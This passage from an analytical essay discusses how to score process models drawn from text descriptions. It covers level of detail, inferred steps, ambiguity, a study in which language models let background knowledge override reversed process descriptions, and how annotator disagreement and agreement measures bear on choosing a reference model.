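| Several partners each, links inside a box don't count | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The modeller made no mistake about the order of the work, but the first rule gives a Jaccard index of 1/7, or about 0.14. If the coarse model were the reference instead, precision and recall would swap and the Jaccard index would stay the same. A modeller who is more detailed than the reference therefore scores just as badly as one who is less detailed.

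Part of the penalty remains under any rule that counts the links hidden inside a box as missing. A simple chain of *n* tasks has *n* + 1 links. If the reference has *n* tasks and the tested model has a smaller number *m*, then:

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{m+1}{n+1}$$

Against a reference of twelve tasks, a chain of nine can't have a recall above 10/13, or about 0.77, however good it is.

The rule in the last row removes the penalty by merging the reference's boxes in the same way before comparing the links. It can still detect real faults. For example, at the start of the forecast process, the clerk asks for data before recording the request. After the merge, the reference has an arrow from "receive forecast request" to "handle data" and another back. The five-activity model has only the first arrow, so it loses a point for the wrong ordering.

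Unfortunately, the same rule gives full marks to start → handle forecast → end, a useless diagram in which one box covers everything and leaves no links to get wrong. Even if the hidden links count as missing, its Jaccard index is 2/5, well above the 1/7 that the sensible two-task model received under one-to-one matching.

In some pairs of models, neither model is simply a more detailed version of the other. Suppose one modeller divides an order into "receive and check order" and "pack and ship goods", and another into "receive order", "check order and pack goods" and "ship goods". The second modeller's middle box overlaps both of the first modeller's boxes, so the match is many-to-many. Merging steps makes the two models agree only if everything goes into one box, which leaves nothing to compare. Zacks and Tversky's results give some reason to hope that such overlaps are less common than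 neat nesting, although they studied people watching films.

A scorer who accepts one-to-many matches therefore needs a limit on how much one box may cover. The scorer can't derive that limit from the diagrams. Kuss argues that the evaluation of matches should depend on the application. The limit should too, because a box small enough for AOK's managers could be far too large for its human resources department.

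## Inferred steps: what readers add that the text does not state

Differences in level of detail concern work that the text at least mentions. Modellers also draw steps that it doesn't mention, which is part of how Klievtsova and colleagues explained the low scores of their human models. Some of these additions are as certain as the text itself, and others are plainly wrong. Take this description of a repair shop:

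"The customer hands in a laptop at the counter. The clerk writes a repair ticket. The technician replaces the faulty part. The customer pays and takes the laptop home."

A modeller could add any of the steps below. The table runs from the strongest support in the text to the weakest.

| Grade | Added step | What the text has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Receive laptop | If a customer hands in a laptop, somebody at the shop receives it. |
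| Needed for coherence | Find the fault | The technician can't deliberately replace "the faulty part" until someone knows which part it is. |
| Likely | Test laptop after repair | Most shops would do this, but the text makes sense without it. |
| Merely possible | Order a new part | The shop may have the part in stock. |
| Contradicted | Post laptop to customer | The customer takes it home. |

One way to grade a step is to imagine that it never happened. If nobody received the laptop, the description would be false. If nobody found the fault, it would be unclear how the technician knew what to replace. But if the shop skipped the test or didn't need to order a part, the description would be just as true and sensible. Those two steps differ only in how common they are in repair shops, so careful people who know different shops may grade them differently.

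Modellers can place even a well-supported step at different points in the process. The clerk might find the fault at the counter before writing the ticket, or the technician might find it later at the workbench. Two modellers who both add "find the fault" can therefore draw different arrows to and from it.

### How readers bridge a gap

Psychologists call it bridging when a reader supplies a missing link to connect a sentence with what came before. *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) describes experiments from 1974 that tested whether bridging takes extra time.

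Sixteen people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they felt they had understood the second one. One pair was "Horace got some beer out of the car. The beer was warm." In another version, Horace got out "some picnic supplies", so the reader had to assume that the supplies included beer. Across all the pairs, people took an average of 835 milliseconds to understand the second sentence when they didn't need to make such an assumption and 1,016 milliseconds when they did.

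A follow-up experiment tested whether the sentence was easier simply because readers had seen the word "beer" twice. It used "Horace was especially fond of beer", which includes the word but puts no beer in the scene. Readers still took about 140 milliseconds longer than when Horace got the beer out of the car.

Small words such as "again" can also require readers to infer a step. In a third experiment, people took longer to understand that Larry "got drunk again" this Christmas if they had read in the previous sentence only that he went to a lot of parties last Christmas. In a process description, "the manager checks the form again" likewise implies an earlier check, even if the text has not mentioned one.

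The reading times show that people do extra work, but not what they add. Clark and Haviland point out that different listeners will build different bridges. Their example is "Mavis liked Marvin very much. What he did was give her a diamond brooch." Marvin may have given her the brooch to make her like him, or because she already did. In a process model, these readings would be arrows in opposite directions. Clark and Haviland guess that listeners choose the most direct bridge and assume no more than they have to, but say this still needs study.

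### How far readers go beyond the text

Psychologists agree that readers build bridges like these. In the 1990s they argued about how much else readers infer as a matter of routine.

*Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994) argues for the constructionist view that readers actively search for meaning. Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019) describes this search as trying to answer "why" questions. Readers infer what caused an event and what larger goal an action serves, because these explain what is happening.

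Under Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff's 1992 minimalist hypothesis, readers make fewer inferences. Unless they have a special goal or strategy, they routinely make only two kinds: those that connect neighbouring sentences and those that rest on quickly available information. Under both accounts, a reader of the repair text should work out that "the faulty part" belongs to the laptop. The accounts are more likely to differ on whether the reader also infers why the customer wants the laptop repaired.

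There is evidence on both sides. *Superordinate Goal Inferences* cites earlier experiments in which readers inferred characters' larger goals when they had enough time. Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, cite work by Albrecht and O'Brien in which readers made inferences about the main character even though the neighbouring sentences already fitted together. This result is hard to reconcile with strict minimalism.

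But readers may not even work out who a pronoun refers to. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, reports experiments with short texts about two people of different sexes, such as Mary and John. The last sentence referred to one of them as "she" or "he". Readers who had worked out who "she" was should then have recognised the name "Mary" relatively faster than "John". At a normal reading speed they didn't. With a much slower procedure they did, but only if the texts were short enough for them to predict what was coming. McKoon warns that the texts were unusual, since ordinary writing seldom has two equally prominent candidates for a pronoun.

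A modeller who has to assign each task in a diagram to someone must infer who performs it when the text doesn't say, whereas a reader can leave the question open. Some of the variation between models may come from these inferences.

Noordman and colleagues found that readers' goals also affect which inferences they make. Their texts included the sentence "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." To see why the second half explains the first, a reader has to infer that a propellant must not react with the product in the spray can. If readers made this inference while reading, they should have read the sentence faster when an earlier one had stated it. They were not significantly faster, so most of them probably did not make the inference. But when the researchers asked beforehand how spray cans work, readers without the earlier sentence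 took 5.4 seconds to read the chlorine sentence, compared with 4.7 for those who had it.

Knowledge had a similar effect. Doctoral students in economics and in other fields read that American exports were falling because inflation was harming the country's competitiveness. The economists took significantly longer when the text hadn't already explained the link between competitiveness and exports, which suggests they were working it out. The other students knew all the terms, but their delay was small enough to be chance.

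*Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, calls the dispute a false dichotomy, because connecting even two neighbouring sentences often takes the kind of processing that constructionists describe. The dispute matters less for process modelling, because the minimalist hypothesis concerns reading without special goals, and a modeller reads specifically to find out how each step leads to the next. Under both accounts, such a reader can infer a great deal, especially if they know the work. These experiments make differences between modellers plausible but do not measure them, because no participant drew a diagram.

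### People fill the same gap differently

Filip Boltužić and Jan Šnajder's *Fill the Gap!* (2016) comes closer to the modeller's task because people had to write down what they added. Annotators received a user's claim from an online debate and a more general claim it was meant to support, and wrote the unstated premises that lead from the first to the second.

Suppose someone writes that criminals sell marijuana and pay no tax on it, and the general claim is that the government could control a legal market. One annotator might add only that governments control what they tax. Another might also add that legal sellers would replace the criminals and pay tax. Both fill the gap, but the second uses more and smaller steps.

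The annotators in the study differed in how many premises they wrote and in what those premises contained. This is good evidence that people who agree on where an argument starts and ends can still disagree about the steps in between. It is weaker evidence about process models, because a debater's claim can be many steps from its conclusion, while the next sentence of a process description usually describes the next thing that happens.

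### When the text leaves the order open

A text can also state steps without making their order clear, as in "The clerk orders the part and then informs the customer. Meanwhile, the technician cleans the laptop." "Meanwhile" might mean while the clerk informs the customer, or during everything the clerk does. On the first reading, the technician starts cleaning only after the clerk has ordered the part. The table shows which sequences each reading permits.

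| Order of the work | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| order, inform, clean | permitted | permitted |
| order, clean, inform | permitted | permitted |
| clean, order, inform | not permitted | permitted |
| inform, order, clean | not permitted | not permitted |

A modeller normally picks one reading, and anyone who later sees only the diagram can't tell that the text allowed others. In *Dealing with Behavioral Ambiguity in Textual Process Descriptions* (2016), Han van der Aa, Henrik Leopold and Hajo Reijers propose keeping all the interpretations of an ambiguous text together in a "behavioural space". Someone checking whether staff followed the description can then answer "possibly" as well as "yes" or "no". In the example, the sequences in the top two rows comply under every interpretation, the one in the bottom row complies under none, and "clean, order, inform" might comply.

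This is more transparent than a silent guess, but the number of interpretations can grow quickly. A text with ten independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations. The method also works only because the steps are known. It can't list every step a reader might add, since, as Clark and Haviland note, the number of possible bridges is in theory infinite.

### When a familiar process overrides the text

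Language models also fill gaps with general knowledge. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the description. The paper uses "knowledge-driven hallucination" for output that contradicts explicit evidence because the language model's background knowledge has overridden it.

The team took four familiar processes: a sales order, a booking system, complaint handling and an internal audit. They made two strange variants of each. The reversed variant ran the steps backwards, and the shuffled variant kept the diagram's shape but swapped the task labels at random. The reversed sales order begins with an optional order confirmation and ends when the department "receives a potential customer inquiry".

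Ten language models received each variant as a written description and, separately, as an event log, a record of the order in which steps took place. They included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, all from 2024 or 2025 and now well behind the best systems. The prompt listed every task label, so the experiment tested whether the models reordered the steps, not whether they invented new ones.

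The team compared each process model with the standard, reversed and shuffled originals, using a similarity score based on how the tasks can follow one another. They counted it as a hallucination when a strange input produced a model closest to the standard one. They excluded cases where all three scores were below 0.1.

With the usual prompt, this happened in 27 of 80 attempts for descriptions and 20 of 80 for logs. The team suggests that logs are harder to misread because they are less ambiguous than prose. A stricter prompt, which told the language models to disregard their background knowledge and rely entirely on the input, cut the numbers to 13 and 10.

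The published scores also show where the stricter prompt helped. The next table gives the similarity to the correct original for written descriptions, averaged over all ten language models and four processes.

| Description | Usual prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Reversed | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The strict prompt did not worsen overall results on ordinary descriptions. Nearly all of its benefit came from shuffled descriptions, and results on reversed ones barely improved.

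The systems behaved very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on standard descriptions (0.80) but fell to 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones. o4-mini scored higher on reversed descriptions (0.64) than on standard ones (0.53). Kourani and colleagues found no direct relationship between a language model's size and its faithfulness to the input.

The choice of text mattered at least as much. With the usual prompt, all ten language models produced the standard process for the reversed booking description, but none did so for the reversed complaint description, which they modelled almost perfectly. Two of the eight strange descriptions, the reversed booking process and the shuffled complaint process, account for 17 of the 27 cases. More than half of the 13 cases that remained under the strict prompt came from the reversed booking description. The experiment shows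 convincingly that the effect exists, but the rate of 27 in 80 could be quite different with another eight texts.

Some of the cases are also marginal. Cohere's command-r counted as hallucinating on the reversed booking process because its diagram had a similarity of 0.12 to the standard process and 0.02 to the reversed one. The diagram resembles neither version, so it is more likely to be generally confused than to reflect prior knowledge of how bookings usually work.

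### Reading between the lines or hallucinating?

If a language model adds "test laptop" to the repair process, the addition is not a hallucination by Kourani and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the text rules out a test. Somebody may well call it one anyway, though if an experienced clerk added the same step, colleagues would probably say that the clerk had understood what the text implied.

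People can also miss contradictions in a text. In another of Noordman and colleagues' experiments, the spray-can text stated that propellants must combine with the product, the opposite of what a later sentence requires. Of the people asked to check the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed the contradiction, as did 45% of those warned that there might be an inconsistency. These readers probably missed it because they knew too little about propellants, whereas the language models seem to have relied too heavily on background knowledge.

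Kourani and colleagues' experiment included no human modellers, so it can't show whether people would have followed the strange descriptions more faithfully. Reversed events are hard for people too. *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) discusses a passage from a novel in which a rotten peach goes from the garbage to the table, hardens, and travels back to the grocer and the tree. The events don't seem to connect until the narrator reveals that time flows backward. The descriptions in the experiment came with no such explanation.

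One good reason to trust the clerk more is that the clerk may have seen this shop test its laptops, while a language model knows only what repair shops usually do. But that is a difference in evidence, and a new employee who has never visited the workshop is in much the same position as the language model. It would be fairer to judge the addition by whether it is compatible with the text and whether the purpose of the model being built allows it, regardless of who or what made it.

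In the repair shop example, "Post laptop to customer" fails the first question. "Test laptop" passes it, but whether it passes the second depends on what the diagram is for. In a draft that the staff will correct, it is a useful prompt, ideally marked as a guess. In a record for a safety auditor, it could do real harm by documenting a check that perhaps nobody carries out. "Find the fault" belongs in both versions, though the auditor's should leave open who does it until someone has asked.

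Whether an added task is compatible with the text can also depend on how the modeller connects it. GPT-4 sometimes turned an example in a text into a separate task. If a description says that the clerk may request further documents, "for example a passport", then adding the task "request passport" contradicts the description if the task is compulsory, but not if it is on an optional branch.

What a text leaves out is harder to interpret. Clark and Haviland, following the philosopher Paul Grice, note that listeners take "I have four sisters" to mean exactly four, although the sentence would be literally true of someone with five. We expect speakers to give as much information as the occasion requires. A reader who expects the same of a process description will assume it lists every step, so adding a test would contradict what the author seems to mean, even if it doesn't contradict the words.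 This is probably the right way to read a checklist that staff must follow exactly. It makes less sense for a summary of an interview, because people leave out whatever they think is obvious.

The reversed sales order exposes a different weakness. If a manager had typed the steps in the wrong order by mistake, a modeller who restored the usual order without saying so would describe the company correctly but fail the compatibility test, while one who followed the text would pass with a diagram of something that never happens. It isn't clear from the text alone which modeller is more useful, so it makes sense to ask the manager.

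## Telling legitimate variation from error

Asking the modeller also helps when a model looks wrong. In *Variations in Conceptual Modeling*, Hadar and Soffer (2006) asked 15 software developers each to model a short text about how students register for university courses. When a model seemed inadequate, the researchers interviewed its developer. They dropped the model only if both researchers found fault with it and the interview didn't lead everyone to agree that it represented the situation properly.

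Eleven of the 15 models passed. The researchers then repeated the study at another company, where 14 developers modelled a text about a stockbroking firm, and again 11 models passed. The seven models that failed across the two studies mostly had errors of logic or notation. The 22 that passed also differed from one another. Hadar and Soffer use the word "variation" only for differences like these, between models that people can agree are adequate.

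Soffer and Hadar point out in *Reusability of Conceptual Models* that earlier studies of modelling errors compared everyone's work with one "correct" model by an expert, and didn't report whether they counted every difference as an error.

### How the adequate models differed

The developers drew class diagrams, which show the kinds of things in a situation and the relations between them, but not the order of the work. A box, called a class, represents each kind of thing, such as "student" or "course". Lines between the boxes represent several types of relation. A plain association means only that two things are related. An aggregation means that one thing is part of another, and a composition is a stricter aggregation in which, roughly, the part belongs to a single whole.

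In the registration text, each course has several course groups with their own hours and sometimes their own lecturers. Students fill in a form to join a group, and a secretary adds them by hand. The table shows how the 11 adequate models split on four decisions.

| Decision | Choices |
|---|---|
| Add a general "user" class above student and professor? | 8 yes, 3 no |
| Give the registration form its own class? | 3 yes, 8 no |
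| How does a course relate to its groups? | 4 composition, 4 association, 3 aggregation |
| How does a student relate to a course group? | 4 association, 4 with the student as part of the group, 3 with the group as part of the student |

On the third decision, the developers agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Only 15 of the 55 possible pairs of developers (27%) made the same choice. Yet Hadar and Soffer had accepted all 11 models.

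The developers had sensible reasons for some of their choices. One left out the registration form because it exists only briefly, to connect a student with a group. Someone who had to design the form would have an equally good reason to include it.

The fourth decision is harder to class as legitimate variation. Three developers made the course group part of the student, and Hadar and Soffer accepted their models. Later in the paper, they note that the same developers also made the professor part of the course group. If a part of a part is itself a part, the professor is then part of the student. Hadar and Soffer call this direction inappropriate, so one of their legitimate variations looks like an error. But this isn't certain, because a part of a part isn't always part of the whole. A researcher's brain is part of the researcher, and the researcher is part of a research group, but we wouldn't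 call the brain part of the group.

Class diagrams don't show steps, so they can't show whether developers break work down to the same level of detail. In Soffer and Hadar's earlier pilot study, four experts modelled an organisation's purchasing requirements in a language that does include processes. Only one of them split "close purchase order" into closing the order lines and closing the header.

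### One right model or several

Whether 22 different models can all be right depends partly on what a model is supposed to represent. Hadar and Soffer describe two positions. Realists hold that a model should faithfully represent an objective reality, so only one model is acceptable and any difference from it is a mistake. Relativists hold that reality is what a community says it is, so a model represents how a person or group perceives the situation, and several models can be adequate.

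Hadar and Soffer, who take the relativist side, compare two sets of modelling rules, each based on an ontology (a general theory of what kinds of things exist). Evermann and Wand's rules forbid compositions. Guizzardi and colleagues' framework requires one whenever a part can't be shared, such as an engine, which can't be in two cars at once. A modeller can't follow both, and Hadar and Soffer conclude that there is no single "correct" model.

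That doesn't quite follow, since a realist could reply that at least one of the two ontologies is wrong. But someone can be a realist about the university without being a realist about diagrams. Whether a student has registered for a course can be a matter of fact even if there is no fact about whether the registration form should have its own box. On this milder view, a model is wrong if it implies something false or leaves out something its users need, and otherwise the modeller is free to choose.

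Lauer and colleagues assume that a reference contains every true statement about the process and no false ones, which is close to the stricter realism. But a list of every true statement has no natural end. For example, it is true that the clerk checks the order, and also that the clerk picks it up, reads the first line and reads the second.

*The link between data modeling approaches and philosophical assumptions* (1997) argues that designers' choice of a modelling approach has little or nothing to do with philosophical assumptions.

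### Description or design

People who plan databases have a more practical version of the same dispute. Some think data modelling describes the information an organisation has, while others think it designs a structure to hold that information. Graeme Simsion interviewed 17 prominent practitioners and counted six who leaned towards description, seven towards design and four towards neither (Simsion 2007, *Data Modeling News from the Ivory Tower*). One said, "If we are both experts we should come up with the same solution." Another expected two very good modellers to come up with completely different ones.

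Simsion then collected questionnaires and models from 459 people at classes and seminars, nearly all with more than a year's experience. In one exercise, two business people described a real problem on video, in less than a page of words. Participants handed in 93 models, and Simsion and an assistant judged about two thirds of them workable. Nineteen experts then looked at ten of the models, and four of the ten each received at least three votes as the best. This fits an earlier complaint by Moody and Shanks (1998), in *What Makes a Good Data Model?*, that even experts hardly agree on what makes a data model good.

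The 93 models used 291 different names for the things the database should keep records about, even after Simsion had merged obvious synonyms. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes the models that wouldn't have worked, and because two models can have the same structure under different names.

A second exercise gives better evidence because it left less room for interpretation. Participants received a list of 22 pieces of information and only had to organise them into tables. Almost all of the 83 models were workable. Simsion examined 39 of them closely and found 39 different structures, each of which would have needed different program code.

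Ordinary modellers could produce this much variety. If 39 people each made ten independent yes-or-no choices at random, there would be about an even chance that no two models matched. A process description that leaves ten small decisions open could lead to models that vary just as much.

Simsion, Shanks and Milton (2012) conclude in *Data modeling* that data modelling, as people practise it, is closer to design than to description. Not every answer is acceptable, though, since about a third of the models in the first exercise weren't workable. In design, according to Simsion's earlier article *You're Making It Up! Data Modeling*, people talk about "good, very good, and great solutions" instead of the right description. An evaluator should therefore ask how good a model is, and distance from one particular solution is a poor measure of that.

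Simsion also reviewed 59 earlier experiments on data modelling. Only 147 of their 3,210 participants had at least a year of practical experience. In most of the experiments, the researchers had worked backwards from a solution to the problem, which built a single right answer into the test. The 2026 benchmark that uses ChatGPT to write descriptions of existing BPMN diagrams has the same design.

### Noise or signal

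Annotators usually have less freedom than modellers because they choose labels from a fixed list. Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one right label and treated disagreement as noise to remove by discussion or majority vote.

Much of the evidence against this assumption comes from natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether one sentence makes a second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers relabel nearly 500 such pairs. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes their results as showing that noise can't explain away the disagreements. A later dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and most items remained divided. If the disagreement came from occasional slips,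 nearly all of the 100 labels for each item should have been the same.

In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences in labelling that have valid reasons. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that researchers first saw disagreement as noise and then as a useful signal, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They focus mainly on datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. They cite a study of two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases.

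The last step of their argument is about respecting different human values. It is weaker for process models, because modelling "receive and check order" as one box or two doesn't involve anyone's values. But disagreement can still reveal a problem in the text or the instructions.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to process modelling.

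| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Leaving out a check that the text mentions |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Nobody said how finely to divide the work |
| Impossibility | The data don't settle the answer | The text doesn't say who finds the fault in the laptop |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or assumptions | Deciding whether packing is important enough for its own task |
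| Identity | The wrong sort of annotator answered | A language model fills in a survey about what clerks prefer |

Low agreement does not always mean that annotators made mistakes. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. This is unfair, and it can't help if the instructions are unclear, because the next annotators will have the same problem.

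### Agreement as a number

Suppose two annotators read 20 sentences and decide whether each one describes a task.

| | B: task | B: no task |
|---|---|---|
| **A: task** | 12 | 2 |
| **A: no task** | 2 | 4 |

They agree on 16 of 20 sentences, or 80%, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator said "task" for 14 of the 20 sentences, or 70%. If they had distributed those answers at random, both would have said "task" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both "no task" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. So *p*ₑ is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

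Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 4/20, or 0.20. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the probability that two answers drawn at random without replacement from all 40 (28 "task" and 12 "no task") differ. This is 2 × 28 × 12 / (40 × 39), or about 0.43, which gives an alpha of about 0.54. Alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa, since it can handle more than two annotators and missing answers, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. Fleiss' kappa also works for more than two annotators.

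These numbers depend on both the material and the annotators. If nearly all the sentences described tasks, so that the four cells of the table were 15, 2, 2 and 1, the annotators would still agree on 80%, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. Harvey and colleagues mention a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and report that researchers have no clear threshold for a good score. PET's team used F1, which does not correct for chance.

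Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result. It doesn't establish validity, meaning that the measurement captures what it is supposed to. If a manual told both annotators to mark every verb as a task, they could reach a kappa close to 1 while wrongly marking the "is" in "the form is on the desk" as a task. Low agreement doesn't prove that the answers are invalid, either, as Hadar and Soffer's accepted models show.

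Pursuing agreement can make the data worse. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had gone through trial transcripts marking references that stereotyped women. The team found it hard to agree sentence by sentence, so it switched to longer passages. A stereotype that came up three times in one exchange now counted once. The team lost some of what it wanted to measure, because repetition probably affects how a listener takes a stereotype.

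Researchers could also check whether an annotator gives the same answer later, which helps to separate a stable opinion from a slip. Such checks are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported one.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

To separate errors from variation, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items from ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

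In one item, newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the annotators had to decide whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral", because the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. One chose "contradiction", because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The study's rule follows the annotator's own later judgement, so the label counts as an error. It would have counted as valid if the rule had followed the majority of the other annotators.

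The table shows what remained after each kind of check. The second column counts a label once per item, however many annotators gave it.

| Labels kept | Number | Average per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by at least one annotator who gave them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most colleagues | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 labels, 129 (15%) were errors that the annotators themselves recognised. Many items still had more than one label after either check, which is good evidence that the data contain both errors and legitimate variation. The rise in alpha is less informative, especially in the last row, because deleting the labels that most colleagues reject will almost inevitably raise agreement among the rest. The 15% rate shouldn't be applied to annotation in general, because the researchers drew the items from a set already known for disagreement.

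The study suggests that majority votes can discard legitimate labels. The team ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. That is more than double the overall error rate, so unusual answers are worth checking. But someone had explained each of the other 65 and still accepted it a month or more later.

Self-checking won't catch a consistent misunderstanding, because the person who holds it will stand by the mistake. Other people may give up a sound answer after reading a colleague's confident explanation. *EVADE* (2025) extends the approach to explanations written by language models, which raises the question of how far to trust a model's reasons.

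### Stable differences between annotators

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data to find out where the disagreement comes from. Their statistical model separates item difficulty from annotators' lasting habits and from passing influences such as tiredness.

Chew and colleagues found different patterns depending on how they defined an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, nearly all the systematic variation was between annotators. They conclude that stable personal differences describe the disagreement better than a single shared truth with some hard items.

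This seems too strong. In a third analysis, they modelled whether one annotator would accept another's explanation. Their own formula supports individual truths only if the explanation's author, and particular pairings of author and judge, account for much more variance than the item does. The author accounted for 0.02 and the pairing for 0.23, against 0.94 for the item. The largest variance, 1.16, was due to the judge. But a strict judge doesn't necessarily read the text differently from a lenient one, and with only four annotators, one unusually strict person could account for much of that variance.

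The evidence better supports the modest claim that the annotators aren't interchangeable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the same four people used the labels in different proportions. Chew and colleagues also caution that stable patterns don't prove several answers are true. Two annotators may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, such as choosing "entailment" whenever two sentences have many words in common.

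### What better guidelines remove

Clearer instructions would remove some of this variation, but instructions can serve different purposes. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines set out one view for everyone to apply, from descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own. Disagreement under a prescriptive scheme means that someone has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, whereas under a descriptive scheme it may be what the researchers want to study.

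In *Applying ontology-based rules to conceptual modeling*, Soffer and Hadar (2007) tested how modelling rules affect class diagrams. Seventy-three students modelled two texts, one about course registration and one about a transport firm, and 37 of them learned seven rules between the two tasks. The rules had a statistically significant effect on two kinds of variation, but some of the other kinds had too few cases to tell.

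A rule about notation had by far the larger effect. A modeller can draw a relation as a bare line or add a box for its details, and the rule was always to add the box. The share of two-way relations with a box rose by 57 percentage points among students who learned the rule and fell by 2 points in the other group. The box doesn't change the meaning of the relation, as Soffer and Hadar point out, so the rule made the diagrams more alike but no more accurate.

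Another rule banned general classes such as "user". It was just as easy to follow but had no measurable effect. Several students had objected in class that leaving out such classes leads to poor design, and those who had used them before seem to have kept doing so.

The rules also couldn't help when students understood the situation differently. One student assumed that every course group has a different lecturer. When the researchers asked what would happen if someone taught two groups, the student replied, "I never saw such a case here". Soffer and Hadar treat this as a difference in how people perceive the domain. But the text says that groups have different lecturers only "at times", so the student seems to have relied on experience of one university instead of the text, much as Kourani and colleagues' language models relied on familiar processes.

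### The effect on annotated procedures

The PcMSP dataset shows how extra rules affect agreement on texts that are closer to process descriptions. For *PcMSP*, Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2022) had four annotators label and link the operations, materials and conditions in instructions for making crystalline materials, taken from 305 scientific articles. After a first round, two of the annotators studied typical examples and added rules for the most debatable points. Two lead annotators then annotated half of the documents again. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for each round.

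| What had to match | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words and their type | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Type, where the words already matched | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Complete link, including the words at both ends | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Type of link, where both ends already matched | 0.90 | 0.91 |

When annotators marked the same words, they almost always agreed on how to classify them. Most of the disagreement was about which words to mark, and agreement on this clearly improved under the new rules. Some of the improvement may have come from the choice of annotators, since the leads probably knew the rules better than anyone. Even so, agreement on complete links reached only 0.54.

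Software assistance can have a similar effect to rules. Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues (2024), in *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents*, asked 31 people to annotate process descriptions from PET, with and without automatic suggestions. At best, F1 improved by 0.224, or 38.9%, which implies a rise from about 0.58 to 0.80. With help, complete beginners could do about as well as experts.

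The suggestions surely prevented some oversights, because people easily miss things in a text where most words need a label. But the system that made the suggestions had learned from other PET texts, and F1 measured how close people came to PET's own labels. Neuberger and colleagues mention that most people would intuitively mark "decides" as an activity, while PET's guidelines don't. Someone who accepts the suggestion for that word gets a better score without understanding the process any better. The headline figures don't separate this effect from the prevention of real mistakes.

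One way to tell variation from error would be to show annotators the text again before showing them the rule. An annotator who overlooked "checks it" will probably notice and correct the mistake. Someone who wrote "receive and check order" as a single task will point out that both actions are there, and will split them only on learning that the guidelines require one task per verb. That annotator has replaced one defensible answer with another. The change can still be worthwhile, for example if an organisation wants to combine models from several departments, but it doesn't show that the original answer was wrong.

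A convention can also introduce errors. Under PcMSP's guidelines, annotators assume that operations happen in the order of the sentences, which Yang and colleagues say is true in most cases. When it isn't, two annotators who follow the rule will agree on the wrong order.

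## What happens to scores when the reference changes

The four-link model is only one possible reference for the sentence about the clerk. Another team might have chosen the coarse Model A, or Model B with its inferred packing step. The table gives the Jaccard index of every model against each reference.

| Reference | Original | Model A (merges) | Model B (adds) | Model C (omits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
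| Original | – | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Model A | 1/6 | – | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 1/7 | – | 1/3 |

Model B scores higher than Model C under the original reference, but lower when Model A is the reference. Each of the other models shares only the last link with Model A, so a model with *n* links scores 1/(*n* + 2), and the shortest model scores highest regardless of quality. Model C is short because its modeller left out the check.

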